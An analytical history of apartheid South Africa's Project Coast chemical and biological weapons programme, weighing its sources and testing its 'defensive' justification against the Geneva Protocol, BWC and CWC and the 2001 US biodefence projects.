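# South Africa's Project Coast and offensive weapons work under a defensive mandate

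## What Project Coast was and how it is known

Project Coast was the secret chemical and biological warfare programme of apartheid South Africa. The Minister of Defence approved it in 1981, and the officers in charge formally closed it in January 1995. They worked under a defensive mandate, which officially permitted weapons-related work on the ground that it protects against such weapons. The stated threat was in Angola, where South African troops were fighting and their commanders said the enemy might use gas. *Project Coast* (2002), a study by Chandré Gould and Peter Folb for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, found that in practice the programme concentrated on poisons for killing opponents of the state and on chemicals that were unsuitable for their stated purpose.

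Project Coast was small by international standards. In her doctoral thesis, *South Africa's chemical and biological warfare programme 1981–1995*, Gould (2005) found no evidence that the South African government wanted biological weapons for large-scale use, as the Soviet Union did. A forensic auditor put the budget for the six financial years from April 1987 at 270 million rand, which covered both setting up and selling off the programme's laboratories.

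### The setting

Apartheid was the system of racial segregation and white minority rule under which the National Party governed South Africa. By the late 1970s the government was at war on its borders and losing control at home. It ruled neighbouring South West Africa, now Namibia, against armed resistance from the South West African People's Organisation (SWAPO). Portugal gave up its colony of Angola after a 1974 coup in Lisbon, and SWAPO's fighters could then operate from there. The South African Defence Force (SADF) invaded Angola in 1975 and armed a rebel movement, UNITA, against the new MPLA government, which had Soviet weapons and Cuban troops. The two sides fought several conventional battles between 1980 and 1988.

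In June 1976 schoolchildren in Soweto, a black township outside Johannesburg, protested against compulsory teaching in Afrikaans. The police fired live ammunition and killed students. General Constand Viljoen, who commanded the SADF when Project Coast began, told Gould that the diplomatic damage had led the military to look at other ways of controlling crowds. In November 1977 the UN Security Council imposed a mandatory arms embargo. South Africa already had a state arms company, Armscor, and the embargo gave the government another reason to make its own weapons.

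P. W. Botha, defence minister from 1966 and prime minister from 1978, fitted all of this into a doctrine of total war. An official inquiry had concluded that the country faced a "total onslaught" from beyond its borders and had recommended a "total national strategy". The theory came from the French general André Beaufre, who held that a state wins a war by directing its military, economic, psychological and political means to one end. Botha saw the fighting on the border and the unrest in the townships as one conflict. An officer who shared that view had little reason to separate a programme for protecting soldiers in Angola from one for use against protesters in Soweto.

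Botha had also removed a civilian check on the armed forces. Until 1973 every military purchase needed the approval of a civilian Defence Secretary, whose authority equalled that of the head of the SADF. Botha abolished the post and gave its work to an officer who ranked below the head of the SADF. Gould judges that a clandestine project like Coast would have been harder to launch before that change.

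South Africa had some earlier experience of chemical weapons. Two South African plants made mustard gas for Britain during the Second World War and closed in July 1945. From 1960 a very small research unit, Mechem, studied chemical compounds and monitored possible threats. It formally belonged to the Department of Trade and Industry, but the SADF alone paid for this work, according to the *South Africa Chemical Overview* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. Gould found no sign that South Africa produced or stockpiled any agent except tear gas between the war and the mid-1980s.

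### The people and the companies

Wouter Basson, a military doctor, ran Project Coast from day to day as its project officer. He joined the SADF as a lieutenant in January 1979, qualified as a specialist in internal medicine, and by March 1981 was an adviser at defence headquarters. He was a colonel by 1985 and a brigadier by 1988.

Basson's formal superior was the Surgeon General, the head of the military medical service, who acted as project manager. General Nico Nieuwoudt held that office until 1988, followed by General Daniel Knobel until 1997. Knobel said Basson was like a son in his house. General Magnus Malan, a former chief of the SADF, approved the programme as Minister of Defence, an office he held from October 1980 to August 1991. General A. J. "Kat" Liebenberg led Special Forces, the branch for covert operations, then the army and finally the whole SADF. Basson reported to him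 on operational matters throughout. A Co-ordinating Management Committee of senior officers (the management committee), chaired by the chief of the SADF, was responsible for supervising the project.

The scientific work took place in front companies, which look private but which the state sets up, funds and directs to hide its own role. Malan authorised three of them.

- Delta G Scientific (Delta G) developed and manufactured chemical agents.
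- Roodeplaat Research Laboratories (RRL) did the biological work and tested Delta G's chemicals on animals.
- Infladel handled money, information and security for the other two until 1990.

Some accounts count a fourth, Protechnik, which tested protective clothing. Gould classes it with Technotek and Lifestyle Management as a private firm that depended on SADF contracts. Former colleagues of Basson's from the Special Forces medical unit ran several of these businesses, so official fronts and private suppliers were less distinct than the list suggests.

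### From approval to closure

In early 1981 Malan met Viljoen and other commanders to discuss whether Cuban forces in Angola might use chemical weapons. The SADF then sent Basson to the United States, England and Taiwan to gather information covertly about other countries' programmes. In August Viljoen released money for a feasibility study. Late that year Malan approved the project and its management committee.

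Chemists started work in 1982 in laboratories at Special Forces headquarters in Pretoria. In early 1985, Delta G moved into a purpose-built factory at Midrand, between Pretoria and Johannesburg. RRL's earliest known document is a list of income and expenditure from November 1983, and the company was still recruiting staff in 1984.

Basson and Knobel divided the programme's history into four phases in a briefing they wrote for the Minister of Defence in August 1993.

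| Phase | Dates | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| Establishment | April 1982 – March 1988 | The SADF set up the front companies. Delta G made some 20 tons of CR, a powerful tear gas. |
| Commercialisation | March 1988 – April 1990 | Managers restructured the companies' accounts to prepare them for sale. |
| Privatisation | April 1990 – September 1991 | The SADF cancelled its research contracts, and managers and staff took over the companies. |
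| "Normalisation" | September 1991 – 1993 | Delta G completed two "new crowd control incapacitants". |

An incapacitant is a chemical meant to disable people temporarily without killing them. The two in the last row were MDMA, better known as Ecstasy, and methaqualone, the street drug Mandrax. The names of the phases come from the two men who had the most to explain, and they describe an orderly business deal. But in 1989, during the "commercialisation" phase, an RRL scientist was keeping a list of the poisons and pathogens he had handed to police and military operators.

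Sources disagree about when the programme ended because they use different events to mark its end. In 1992 the SADF changed the code-name from Coast to Jota for security reasons, so a table that lists projects by name shows Coast ending that year. In January 1993 South Africa signed the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), the treaty that bans chemical weapons and provides for inspections, and the management committee heard that the stocks of drugs and incapacitants had been sent for destruction. President F. W. de Klerk, Botha's successor, had meanwhile ordered 23 officers, including Basson, into early retirement, and Basson left on 31 March 1993. The abstract of Gould's thesis accordingly gives 1993 as the end date.

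But the SADF immediately rehired Basson for twelve months to finish remaining work. On the day of his dismissal, the management committee decided that research on ways of dispersing CR should continue until the end of the 1993/94 financial year. The committee did not close the project until its meeting of 9 January 1995. Gould and Folb give 1995 as the formal end, as does *Verification and Transparency*, a later historical study by Rappert, Tandwa and Gould. 1995 is the right date for determining how long senior officers were answerable for the programme.

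South Africa signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty that bans biological and toxin weapons, on 10 April 1972 and ratified it on 3 November 1975, according to AMPEID's *South Africa*, an entry in a database of national policies and treaties. Gould's chronology mistakenly gives 1972 as the year it became a party. The convention opened for signature on the day South Africa signed and came into force on 26 March 1975, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, so it had no parties in the full sense before then. The error does not affect Gould's argument, because South Africa still ratified the BWC six years before Malan's approval and was bound by it for the whole life of the programme. South Africa did not ratify the CWC until September 1995, after the project had closed.

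### The evidence

Before 1997 journalists had reported that the programme existed and had followed the sale of its companies, but the public knew little about what the companies had made. Much more came to light because of a drugs case. On 29 January 1997 narcotics detectives arrested Basson in a Pretoria park on suspicion of selling Ecstasy. He denied the charge, and a court later acquitted him. National Intelligence Agency agents were already watching his home. That evening they saw a woman drive from the house and leave a bag beside a parked car, and they followed the man who collected it. Detectives raided the man's house the next day and found two trunks of Project Coast documents. Investigators received two more trunkloads in May.

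The trunks were discovered while the Truth and Reconciliation Commission (TRC), which investigated the human rights abuses of the apartheid years, was still sitting. Late in 1997 Gould, a TRC investigator, came across an amnesty application from Jan Lourens, an engineer who had built assassination devices for the programme. Lourens outlined the organisation and named his colleagues. The TRC held a public hearing in June and July 1998, at which it heard 11 witnesses. It also made public 144 documents, including minutes, letters, laboratory reports and briefings for political leaders, which make up most of the material historians now use.

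Those 144 documents are a selection made partly by interested parties. The government had wanted a closed hearing, and it got the TRC's agreement to withhold papers that might help someone make weapons and papers about American and British diplomatic protests. Knobel handed over a further batch three days before the hearing began. It contained what he thought he would need for his own defence, including the minutes of the management committee. Other papers may no longer exist. In November 1989 Basson and Knobel asked the Deputy Auditor for permission to destroy project documents, and they received it the following year. A contractor later copied technical data on to optical disks, and Knobel testified that he had locked thirteen of them in a safe.

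Basson wrote many of the surviving policy papers, which further weakens them as evidence. Gould names him as the author of the reports to political leaders, including the material behind the briefings of De Klerk in 1990 and Nelson Mandela in 1994. No public document from 1981 explains why the SADF wanted the programme, so the official reasons are those Basson wrote down about nine years later, at first for a president who was trying to break with the past. They are also thin. De Klerk's briefing states the aim as "a CBW capacity following the CBW philosophy and strategy", without explaining the philosophy or the strategy, and covers the biological work in two short paragraphs. When Basson presented a written philosophy of chemical warfare to the SADF's commanders later in 1990, he noted that it left out biological warfare because no country was allowed to produce biological weapons.

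Gould interprets this vagueness as a deliberate way to give both writer and recipient plausible deniability, so that superiors could credibly say they did not know what was done. The consistency of the habit supports her interpretation. But officers in any secret project have ordinary security reasons to write as little as possible, and the wording alone cannot distinguish the two motives. Establishing that they sought deniability requires testimony about who asked what and who preferred not to ask.

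The laboratory papers deserve more trust because scientists at RRL and Delta G wrote their reports at the time, for their own managers, when no public hearing was expected. Lists of RRL's research projects also exist for 1985 and 1986. The papers are good evidence that the work they describe took place, but the collection is incomplete, so a project's absence from it is weak evidence that the work was not done.

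Almost every witness had something to protect. Gould writes that Lourens came forward partly to seek absolution, but also for "self-serving and cynical" reasons, because he expected to be exposed and wanted to keep working in South Africa. Two former RRL directors, Daan Goosen and Schalk van Rensburg, talked freely partly because others had grown rich from the sale of the company and they had not. Basson fought his summons in court, lost, and began to testify on 31 July 1998, less than twelve hours before the TRC committee's legal mandate expired.

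The evidence also depends on people's memories, which can be wrong. Vernon Joynt, a Mechem researcher, recalled that in the early 1970s "a young medical major, Wouter Basson" had sounded him out about a chemical weapons industry. But Basson did not join the SADF until 1979, and he joined as a lieutenant. Gould says Basson may have had earlier ties to the Surgeon General, and she dates the approach to sometime between 1975 and 1980. A simpler explanation is that Joynt, writing in 1997, misremembered the decade.

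Basson's criminal trial ran in the Pretoria High Court from October 1999 to April 2002 and ended in his acquittal on all charges. It produced far more material than the TRC hearing, including 153 prosecution witnesses, thousands of pages of documents and an 800-page forensic audit. The judge accepted soldiers' accounts of murdering captives but found that they had falsely named Basson as the supplier of the drugs to escape prosecution themselves. The proceedings were in Afrikaans, and most of the press soon stopped coming. Marléne Burger, a court reporter, was the only journalist who stayed throughout. Gould relied on her daily reports, so much of what English readers know of the testimony comes from Burger.

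Gould also conducted more than 50 interviews between 1997 and 2003. She recorded them, sent her notes to the interviewees to verify, and compared their accounts with one another and with the documents. Their verification shows that they stood by what they said, but not that it was true, and Gould says they wanted to appear in a certain light. Few of them could have given a full account anyway, because Project Coast operated on a need-to-know rule that limited each person to what their own task required.

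Much of the published literature comes from or draws on the same investigators. Gould and Folb, who wrote the early overview *The South African Chemical and Biological Warfare Program* (2000), disclose that they both took part in the TRC's investigation. Gould also co-wrote the UN study and the later historical study, and she notes that the chronologies NTI put online in 2004 draw heavily on her work. When these accounts agree, the evidence is therefore closer to that of one source than of five.

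The main independent assessment comes from Stephen Burgess and Helen Purkitt, two American military researchers, who called the programme sophisticated. Gould and Folb thought its science pedestrian. Gould objects that Burgess and Purkitt relied on *Plague Wars*, a 1999 book by the journalist Tom Mangold and Jeff Goldberg, which claims that South African scientists worked on the Ebola and Marburg viruses. She rejects that claim because no known document mentions such work, every scientist she interviewed denied it, and RRL employed nobody qualified to do it.

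## What international law counts as defensive work

Whether Project Coast was defensive depends partly on what the law allowed a defensive programme to do. Two treaties, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 and the BWC, bound South Africa when Malan approved the project in 1981. The CWC came too late to govern most of the work, but it defines protective work in more detail than either.

### The three treaties

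The members of the Geneva Protocol agreed not to use poison gas or bacteriological weapons against one another in war. The protocol prohibited only use, as UNODA notes, so members could still develop and stockpile the weapons. Many joined on condition that they could answer a gas attack with gas, which made the protocol in effect a promise not to use the weapons first. It also did not apply within a country in peacetime, so a government that poisoned a dissident at home did not violate it, though it might have broken its own criminal law.

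The BWC bans possession as well. Under Article I, members undertake "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or keep two kinds of thing:

- biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities" for which they have no "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful" justification (prophylactic work prevents disease, for instance by vaccination);
- weapons, equipment and delivery devices "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes" or in war.

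The ban applies regardless of the target. It covers both a bomb for use abroad and a toxin that a government keeps for killing one of its own citizens.

The CWC applies a similar test to chemicals. It classes every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and even then the types and quantities must fit the purpose. Article II lists four groups of permitted purposes, in the text published by NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty:

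- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful work;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, to which the work must be "directly related";
- military uses that do not rely on poisoning as a method of warfare, such as toxic rocket fuel;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

Fixed limits apply to Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin and mustard gas, which have little or no use except as weapons. A member may hold them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and never more than one tonne in total. It must make them at a single small-scale facility, which it declares and opens to inspectors. One of the narrow exceptions lets a second facility make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective work.

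The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) sets no quantity limits, has no list of controlled agents and provides for no inspectors, so each government decides for itself how much of an agent it may hold for defensive work. In the 1980s, the BWC governed what Roodeplaat Research Laboratories (RRL), Project Coast's biological front company, could make and keep. No treaty prohibited Delta G, its chemical front company, from making chemical agents, and the Geneva Protocol prohibited South Africa only from using them in war.

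### Why the drafters chose purpose over a list

Both treaties rest on the general purpose criterion, which judges an agent by why someone holds it and in what quantity, not by what it is. A waterworks may keep tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but a single cylinder is a chemical weapon if soldiers keep it to gas a trench. Applying the rule means asking what the holder wants the substance for, whether that purpose is permitted, and whether the type and amount fit it. Arms Control Law's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains that the CWC prohibits a substance by default, unless the holder has one of the four permitted purposes.

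A list of banned agents would have been easier to enforce but would have gone out of date. *New Technologies and the Loophole in the Convention* (1994), an editorial in a bulletin edited by the arms control scholars Matthew Meselson and Julian Perry Robinson, points out that the purpose test covers even chemicals not yet discovered. The test also leaves industry free to use dangerous substances for ordinary purposes. According to Bertha (2023), a legal study of both treaties, the drafters considered the need for definitions that could adapt to new science. The CWC does contain lists, but these guide inspections and do not limit what counts as a weapon.

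The drawback of this flexibility is that the BWC does not explain what makes work protective, or even what counts as research. According to Leitenberg's *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, the draft that Britain presented in July 1969 would have barred members from "research aimed at production" of the forbidden weapons, and an earlier British paper proposed opening suspicious research to international investigation. The American and Soviet diplomats who drafted the final text left out the word "research".

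The United States had its own reason to want room for research. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and confined the American programme to defence. But the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, which carried out his decision, still allowed research into the "offensive aspects" of biological agents where this was "necessary to determine what defensive measures are required". This exception is reasonable, because nobody can design a vaccine or a mask without knowing what it has to stop. It is also broad, since almost any study of a weapon teaches something about defending against it.

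By 1975 American officials had to turn the BWC's wording into instructions. Robert Ingersoll, the deputy secretary of state, observed in *Memorandum From the Deputy Secretary of State (Ingersoll)* that the permitted purposes were "not spelled out by the Convention" and that officials would have to judge types and quantities case by case. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, proposed in his *Memorandum* to President Ford that each agency certify its own compliance. He then sent the agencies a list of permitted activities, which Tucker quotes in *Biological Threat Assessment*. It includes masks, air filters, detectors, decontamination and "vulnerability studies", but not new pathogens or new ways of turning them into weapons. This is a sensible working definition of defensive work, but it was one government's private reading. It did not bind other members of the treaty, and later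 American officials could depart from it.

### Deterrence, retaliation and policing

In ordinary military speech, "defensive" has a wider meaning. Commanders may call a stockpile defensive because it discourages an enemy from attacking, or because they mean to use it only in retaliation. Neither purpose makes a stockpile permissible under the BWC or the CWC.

| Activity | Geneva Protocol | BWC | CWC |
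|---|---|---|---|
| Testing masks, detectors and treatments | No rule | Permits it, within justified types and quantities | Permits it, within types and quantities that fit the purpose |
| Keeping a stockpile to deter attack | No rule | Bans it | Bans it |
| Answering an attack in kind | Many members reserved the right | Bans the weapons it would take | Bans it |
| Using tear gas on rioters at home | No rule | No rule | Permits it |
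| Using tear gas in battle | Members disagreed | No rule | Bans it |

This strictness is practical because a deterrent is credible only if its owner could use it, so it requires the same agents, delivery devices and trained crews as an attack. Iraq claimed in 1995 that it had developed its chemical and biological weapons to deter others, but UN inspectors then found evidence that it had also planned surprise attacks, as Koblentz recounts in *Pathogens as Weapons* (2004).

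Policing is harder to separate from weapons work. The CWC defines a riot control agent as a chemical not listed in its schedules that quickly causes irritation or disabling effects, which wear off soon after exposure ends. NACWC's *Information About the Convention* states that police may use such agents but soldiers may not use them as a method of warfare. Members must declare which ones they hold for riot control. But the treaty does not define "law enforcement", and its only specific rule for law-enforcement chemicals other than riot control agents is that they must not be on Schedule 1. Members do not have to declare even the names of these chemicals. The 1994 editorial warned that a government could develop almost any unlisted chemical, keep its identity secret and describe it as police equipment.

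The negotiators left this gap because they disagreed and ran out of time. A minority of governments wanted to protect uses of disabling chemicals that went beyond normal policing. Others wanted to confine the exception to domestic law enforcement and riot control, which would have ruled out the way American forces used the tear gas CS in Vietnam. One government executed prisoners with toxic chemicals and needed to keep that lawful. As the August 1992 deadline approached, the negotiators settled on wording that each side could accept.

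The editorial favours a strict reading of the CWC, in which the purpose test applies in full to chemicals that cause "temporary incapacitation" because the definition of a toxic chemical includes them. The convention's text supports this reading. In December 2021 the members also decided by vote that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system is not consistent with law enforcement. Many incapacitants act this way, so the decision covers spraying them.

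The remaining difficulty is that the lines between law enforcement, counterinsurgency and low-level conflict may blur, a concern described in Arms Control Today's *Perilous Paths*. Project Coast fell on both sides of those lines. Rappert and colleagues list both a defensive capability for the SADF and chemical agents for crowd control among its primary aims.

### Outward signs of defence and offence

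Since the law depends on purpose, outsiders have to infer purpose from what they can observe, and they can learn little from laboratory work alone. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986) called peaceful and military disease research "virtually indistinguishable". In a 1970 study, Leitenberg wrote that an expert could perhaps tell offensive research from defensive, but that the verdict would depend largely on what the expert already knew or suspected about the whole national programme. He admitted that this was circular. To avoid the circularity, outsiders can look for evidence about the programme beyond the laboratory, where six signs come up repeatedly.

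*Quantity* is the criterion named in the treaties. Testing a gas mask does not take tonnes of nerve agent, so a large stock of a lethal agent is strong evidence of offensive work. A small stock is only weak evidence of defensive work, because very little poison can kill one person. Leitenberg notes that after 1969 the CIA defied presidential orders by keeping a collection of pathogens and toxins in relatively small amounts. Large amounts can also have an innocent purpose, because vaccine makers often have to grow a pathogen in bulk.

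A *delivery device* is stronger evidence of offensive work, because most protective research doesn't need a working weapon and the BWC's clause on devices has no exception for peaceful purposes. But researchers use aerosol chambers to test detectors as well as weapons, and someone who wants to poison an individual may not need a recognisable munition.

A written doctrine for using the weapons comes close to an admission of offensive intent, but investigators seldom find one because governments keep such plans secret. Iraq's claim about deterrence shows that explanations given after exposure have little value as evidence. The absence of a written plan proves even less when officers avoided writing things down, as they did in Project Coast.

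The Russian Foreign Intelligence Service published a list of warning signs in 1993, which Leitenberg reproduces. One sign is the *training of troops*, meaning instruction in using biological weapons, including for sabotage groups. Observers usually see protective training or vaccination, which is ambiguous because an attacker also has to protect its own side. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American commanders grew more worried about anthrax partly because captured Iraqi soldiers had antibodies against it, according to Enemark's *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*. The United States later vaccinated many of its own troops against anthrax.

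Who will use the product separates defensive from offensive work more clearly than most other signs. Masks and vaccines go to ordinary troops and medical units, while poisons for murder go to covert operators. Leitenberg argues that intelligence agencies should have no part in biological defence, citing their role in the Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes and the CIA's record. That goes somewhat too far, since finding out what weapons an enemy has is a normal task for an intelligence agency. A laboratory's official owner can also give false reassurance. Project Coast came under a military medical service, and Biopreparat, a Soviet state pharmaceutical complex that appeared to develop vaccines, used military money to develop weapons.

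*Openness* lets outsiders check all the rest. But honest governments also keep secrets, to hide weak points in their defences or to protect companies' property. Koblentz points out that the safeguards they demand to protect these secrets make it easier for violators to hide. Gould found that South Africa's membership of the BWC influenced the structure of Project Coast, which its planners designed to escape detection.

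Openness can also lead people to misread innocent work. In 2001 a German campaign group, the Sunshine Project, accused the German army's medical laboratories of offensive research, partly because they held bacteria with added resistance to antibiotics. The bacteria already had this resistance when they came from a Swedish defence laboratory, and it was a routine marker for laboratory experiments. The group later conceded that the German army surely had no aggressive intention.

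Analysts therefore consider several signs together. In 1993 an American military intelligence centre listed about forty features that distinguish a biological weapons facility from a legitimate one, and Leitenberg thinks the list works quite well. But it compares weapons plants with commercial drug factories, and a legitimate military defence laboratory would share many of the suspicious features, such as military funding, tight security and filters on the outgoing air. A more useful feature on the list is whether animal tests aim to kill the animals or to protect them.

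### The American projects disclosed in 2001

On 4 September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed three secret American projects. The government described all of them as defensive.

- **Clear Vision** (1997–2000): a contractor working for the CIA built and tested a Soviet-designed bomblet, a small bomb for spreading bacteria.
- **Bacchus** (1999–2000): a Pentagon agency built a small production plant in Nevada from commercially available parts, to learn whether terrorists could do so unnoticed.
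- **Jefferson** (2001): the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a Russian strain of anthrax, to find out whether the American vaccine worked against it.

Enemark describes the Jefferson strain as already made, but Pentagon spokesperson Victoria Clarke said on the day of the disclosure that work had not begun, according to Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*. Leitenberg dates the final approval to mid-October, which fits Clarke's statement and means that the argument in September was about a plan.

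The six signs give a mixed result. The quantities support the US government's case, because the first two projects used only harmless substitutes for real agents and the third was to produce a gram or less. Nobody has produced evidence of a doctrine for using the weapons or of troops training with them. However, the bomblet was a delivery device, and two of the three sponsors were intelligence agencies. The United States also did badly on openness, because it had left all three projects out of its confidence-building measures, the yearly declarations that BWC members make to one another.

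The case that the work was lawful rests on its purpose. The CIA had feared that the Soviet bomblet was for sale and built a model only after failing to buy one. American officials had also asked Russia for a sample of the anthrax strain but had not received it. In both projects, the Americans were studying a weapon or strain that someone else had already developed. Ari Fleischer, the White House spokesperson, called the work "fully in accordance" with the BWC, and Clarke said it had gone through legal review and congressional briefings.

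Critics based their reply on the text of the BWC. Enemark argues that a defensive purpose can justify possessing an agent but not a delivery device, because the treaty bans devices "designed" for hostile use, whatever their owner intends. In his example, a rifle used to stir paint is still designed to fire bullets. James Leonard, who led the American delegation in the BWC negotiations, has explained that the negotiators deliberately worded this clause strictly so that countries could not build all the components of a weapon in the name of defence.

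The critics' reading is strong on Clear Vision but open to some argument. The clause refers to devices for "such agents", and intelligence officials said the CIA's model lacked a fuse and other parts it would have needed to work as a bomb. A defender could say that its makers designed it for a wind tunnel, but a weapons developer would also run wind-tunnel tests of how a bomb spreads its contents. Leonard's account of the negotiations is also strong evidence against this defense.

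Jefferson is easier to defend, since it involved a tiny amount of a known threat and a vaccine that American soldiers were receiving. But Leitenberg reports that the army's main biological defence laboratory had earlier declined to repeat the Russian work because it might infringe the BWC. Bacchus falls between the other two because it made nothing harmful, but its equipment could have produced real anthrax. Enemark ranks the three in the same order, but cautions that nearly all public information about them comes from the same three journalists.

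The officials who approved Clear Vision may have relied in good faith on an American statute that permits a "delivery system" for protective or other peaceful purposes, an exception that the BWC does not contain. The statute, which bars private citizens from making biological weapons, came into force only in 1990, although Scowcroft had told Ford in 1975 that the country would not fully comply with the treaty until it had such a law.

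The review process was also weaker than Clarke suggested. According to Leitenberg, only Clear Vision reached the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, where officials approved it over a State Department lawyer's objection. The council's official for chemical and biological weapons did not know about two of the projects. Tucker adds that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had exceeded the limits in Scowcroft's 1975 list without telling Congress. He thinks the United States would almost certainly have accused Iran of violating the BWC if Iran had run the same projects in secret.

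Other governments said little in public. A European official told Brugger that the disclosures would "make it much easier for others to claim" that their own work was legitimate defence. A few weeks earlier the United States had rejected the format of the negotiations and a draft protocol that would have given the BWC a system of declarations and visits. Few governments had expected that decision, according to Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002) in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*. Clarke denied that the secret projects had anything to do with the decision. In the same answer she objected that the protocol would "make it very hard to do biodefense". Tucker lists the protection of classified threat research among the administration's reasons. BWC members did not set up a working group with verification on its agenda until 2022, according to Dando and Whitby (2024).

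## The case that Project Coast was defensive, tested against the record

South African officers repeatedly said the main reason for Project Coast was that their soldiers in Angola faced an enemy that might use gas. No public document gives their full reasoning, but their briefings and testimony together form an argument with four premises.

1. Soviet-backed forces in Angola had chemical weapons.
2. They might use them on South African troops.
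3. Those troops had no protection, and no other country would provide it.
4. South Africa could not protect them without studying the agents itself.

The argument was plausible in 1981. American intelligence had estimated that there were about 12,000 Cuban soldiers in Angola in early 1976, and the war had escalated since 1978. In June 1980 the Eritrean Relief Association accused Ethiopia's government, which also had Soviet backing, of stockpiling nerve gas for use against Eritrean rebels. Nobody proved the accusation, but Gould thinks such reports would have worried the SADF. General Viljoen told her that South Africa would not have needed its own programme if other countries had supplied masks, protective gear and information. He found it hard to understand why Washington refused. American officials had also accepted the fourth premise when they kept some research into offensive agents after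 1969.

Some officers argued for deterrence as well as protection. Stuart Sterzel, a former Special Forces officer, recalled a warning before the 1987 battles on the Lomba River that Angolan government forces might have brought chemical weapons. He thought South Africa needed a deterrent, or at least the appearance of one. Gould grants that a deterrent might have protected the troops better than suits that were almost unwearable in the Angolan heat. No treaty barred South Africa from holding chemical weapons as a deterrent in the 1980s, although the BWC prohibited holding biological weapons.

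### What the SADF knew about the threat

In about 1977, the SADF's own specialist, Mechem head J. P. de Villiers, wrote a chapter on chemical and biological warfare for the SADF's command manual. He concluded that nobody was threatening to use chemical agents against South African troops. He also wrote that both lethal and irritating agents could help against "terrorists", and that the Geneva Protocol did not forbid a government to use them inside its own country. In another paper that year, he suggested that releasing a non-lethal agent just before a raid on a guerrilla base would make it harder for the people there to fight back or escape. The military therefore had a written case for using chemical weapons about four years before Malan approved a programme to defend against them.

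The fighting in Angola got worse between 1977 and 1981, and Gould accepts that this may explain why the SADF changed its mind. She also offers what she calls a more cynical analysis, in which the SADF used the war as an excuse and was really responding to growing resistance at home. There is no public threat assessment from 1981 to show which explanation is right.

Later witnesses pointed to captured equipment. General Knobel told the Pretoria High Court in 1999 that South African troops had taken vehicles from Cuban soldiers between 1975 and 1980 and found air filters in them. He had also inspected medical bags that contained gas masks and antidotes to nerve gas. He said these finds led the SADF to believe that the Cubans intended to use chemical agents. But Gould and Folb point out that such filters were routine in Soviet military vehicles. The Cubans would have had them whether or not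 anyone planned to use gas in Angola. The antidotes do not show an intent to use gas either, because an army that only feared a gas attack would also carry them.

Helmoed Heitman, who served in the SADF and later wrote for *Jane's Defence Weekly*, said he was present in the early 1980s when South African troops captured what they took for a decontamination truck. The find caused alarm, he said, and convinced people in the SADF that the chemical threat was real. When he looked more closely, he realised that the truck was for embalming bodies, but senior officers apparently never learned this. His account is weak evidence because it is one man's memory, given over the telephone some twenty years later. If it is accurate, it suggests that some of the fear was both sincere and mistaken.

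The first premise is plausible but unproven. The Soviet Union had chemical weapons, but nobody has shown that it sent any to Angola. When Malan approved the project, there was even less evidence for the second premise, that the enemy might use them.

### The disputed reports of chemical attacks

More dramatic evidence came from Aubin Heyndrickx, a Belgian toxicologist at the University of Ghent, who visited Angola in 1986 and 1988. UNITA, the rebel movement that South Africa was arming, briefed him on both trips. He reported to its leader, Jonas Savimbi, that government forces had used chemical weapons on UNITA's soldiers and on civilians. After testing blood and urine from eight patients in February 1988, he wrote that they had "with a high probability" been exposed to nerve gas. He also described a kit for identifying war gases, which UNITA said it had taken from Cuban soldiers. A detection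 kit is protective equipment, so it is weak evidence for the same reason as the air filters.

In the CIA's *Chemical Weapons* (1989), American intelligence agencies jointly reviewed the Ghent findings, objected to each of the tests, and found no substantive evidence that anyone had used lethal agents in Angola.

- *Nerve agents* suppress an enzyme called cholinesterase, but none of the patients had levels significantly outside the normal range. The enzyme usually recovers within ten days, yet the Ghent laboratory claimed to detect exposure a year or more after an attack.
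- *Cyanide* occurs naturally in the body, and the measurable amount rises as a sample ages. The samples had waited months for analysis and had putrefied.
- *Mustard gas* produces recognisable injuries, which none of the patients had.

The laboratory had also not analysed samples from healthy people for comparison. The American analysts thought the most likely cause of the patients' paralysed legs was tri-ortho-cresyl phosphate (TOCP), an additive in fuels and lubricants. One medical facility that treated these patients had stored water in old motor-oil containers. A diet heavy in cassava, a root that can release cyanide, might have made the damage worse.

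The review's analysts never obtained the Ghent samples, and they said they could not exclude limited, undetected use. But Washington was backing UNITA against a Soviet ally and had good reason to welcome proof of Soviet chemical warfare, which makes its agencies' rejection of the claims more credible.

Brian Davey, the doctor who developed the SADF's defensive training, made the best case on the other side at a conference in Pretoria in 1994. *Evidence Points To Sadf Chemical Weapons* (Green, 1994) reported that Davey believed at least 36 UNITA soldiers had developed an abnormal walk. He had seen no woman or child with the condition, although the soldiers lived among the local population. Bad food or an infection should have affected everyone. This is a good argument against cassava as the main cause, but a weaker one against contaminated water that only soldiers drank. Of the 18 soldiers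 whom Western doctors had examined, six blamed smoke from munitions, but Davey said there was "no definite proof yet".

The best-supported allegation concerns adamsite, a much milder chemical that causes vomiting. Shrapnel that Heyndrickx collected in 1986 tested positive for it, and Johan Koekemoer, a chemist at Delta G, reportedly found traces too. Koekemoer was hardly independent, since he worked for Project Coast, but the CIA review also noted signs that someone had used riot-control or vomiting agents. However, many SADF soldiers who testified for the prosecution at Basson's trial had spent years at the front and knew of no chemical attack.

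Basson also knew Heyndrickx before this. In 1984, posing as a policeman, he went with General Lothar Neethling, the head of the police forensic laboratory, to a conference that Heyndrickx hosted in Belgium. The trip does not show that Heyndrickx later wrote what the South Africans wanted. But by 1990 Basson was telling the SADF's commanders that modified Soviet flares had paralysed hundreds of UNITA soldiers, a claim that Gould traces largely to Heyndrickx's reports. The American analysts blamed the same family of chemicals as Basson, but attributed it to contamination rather than a weapon.

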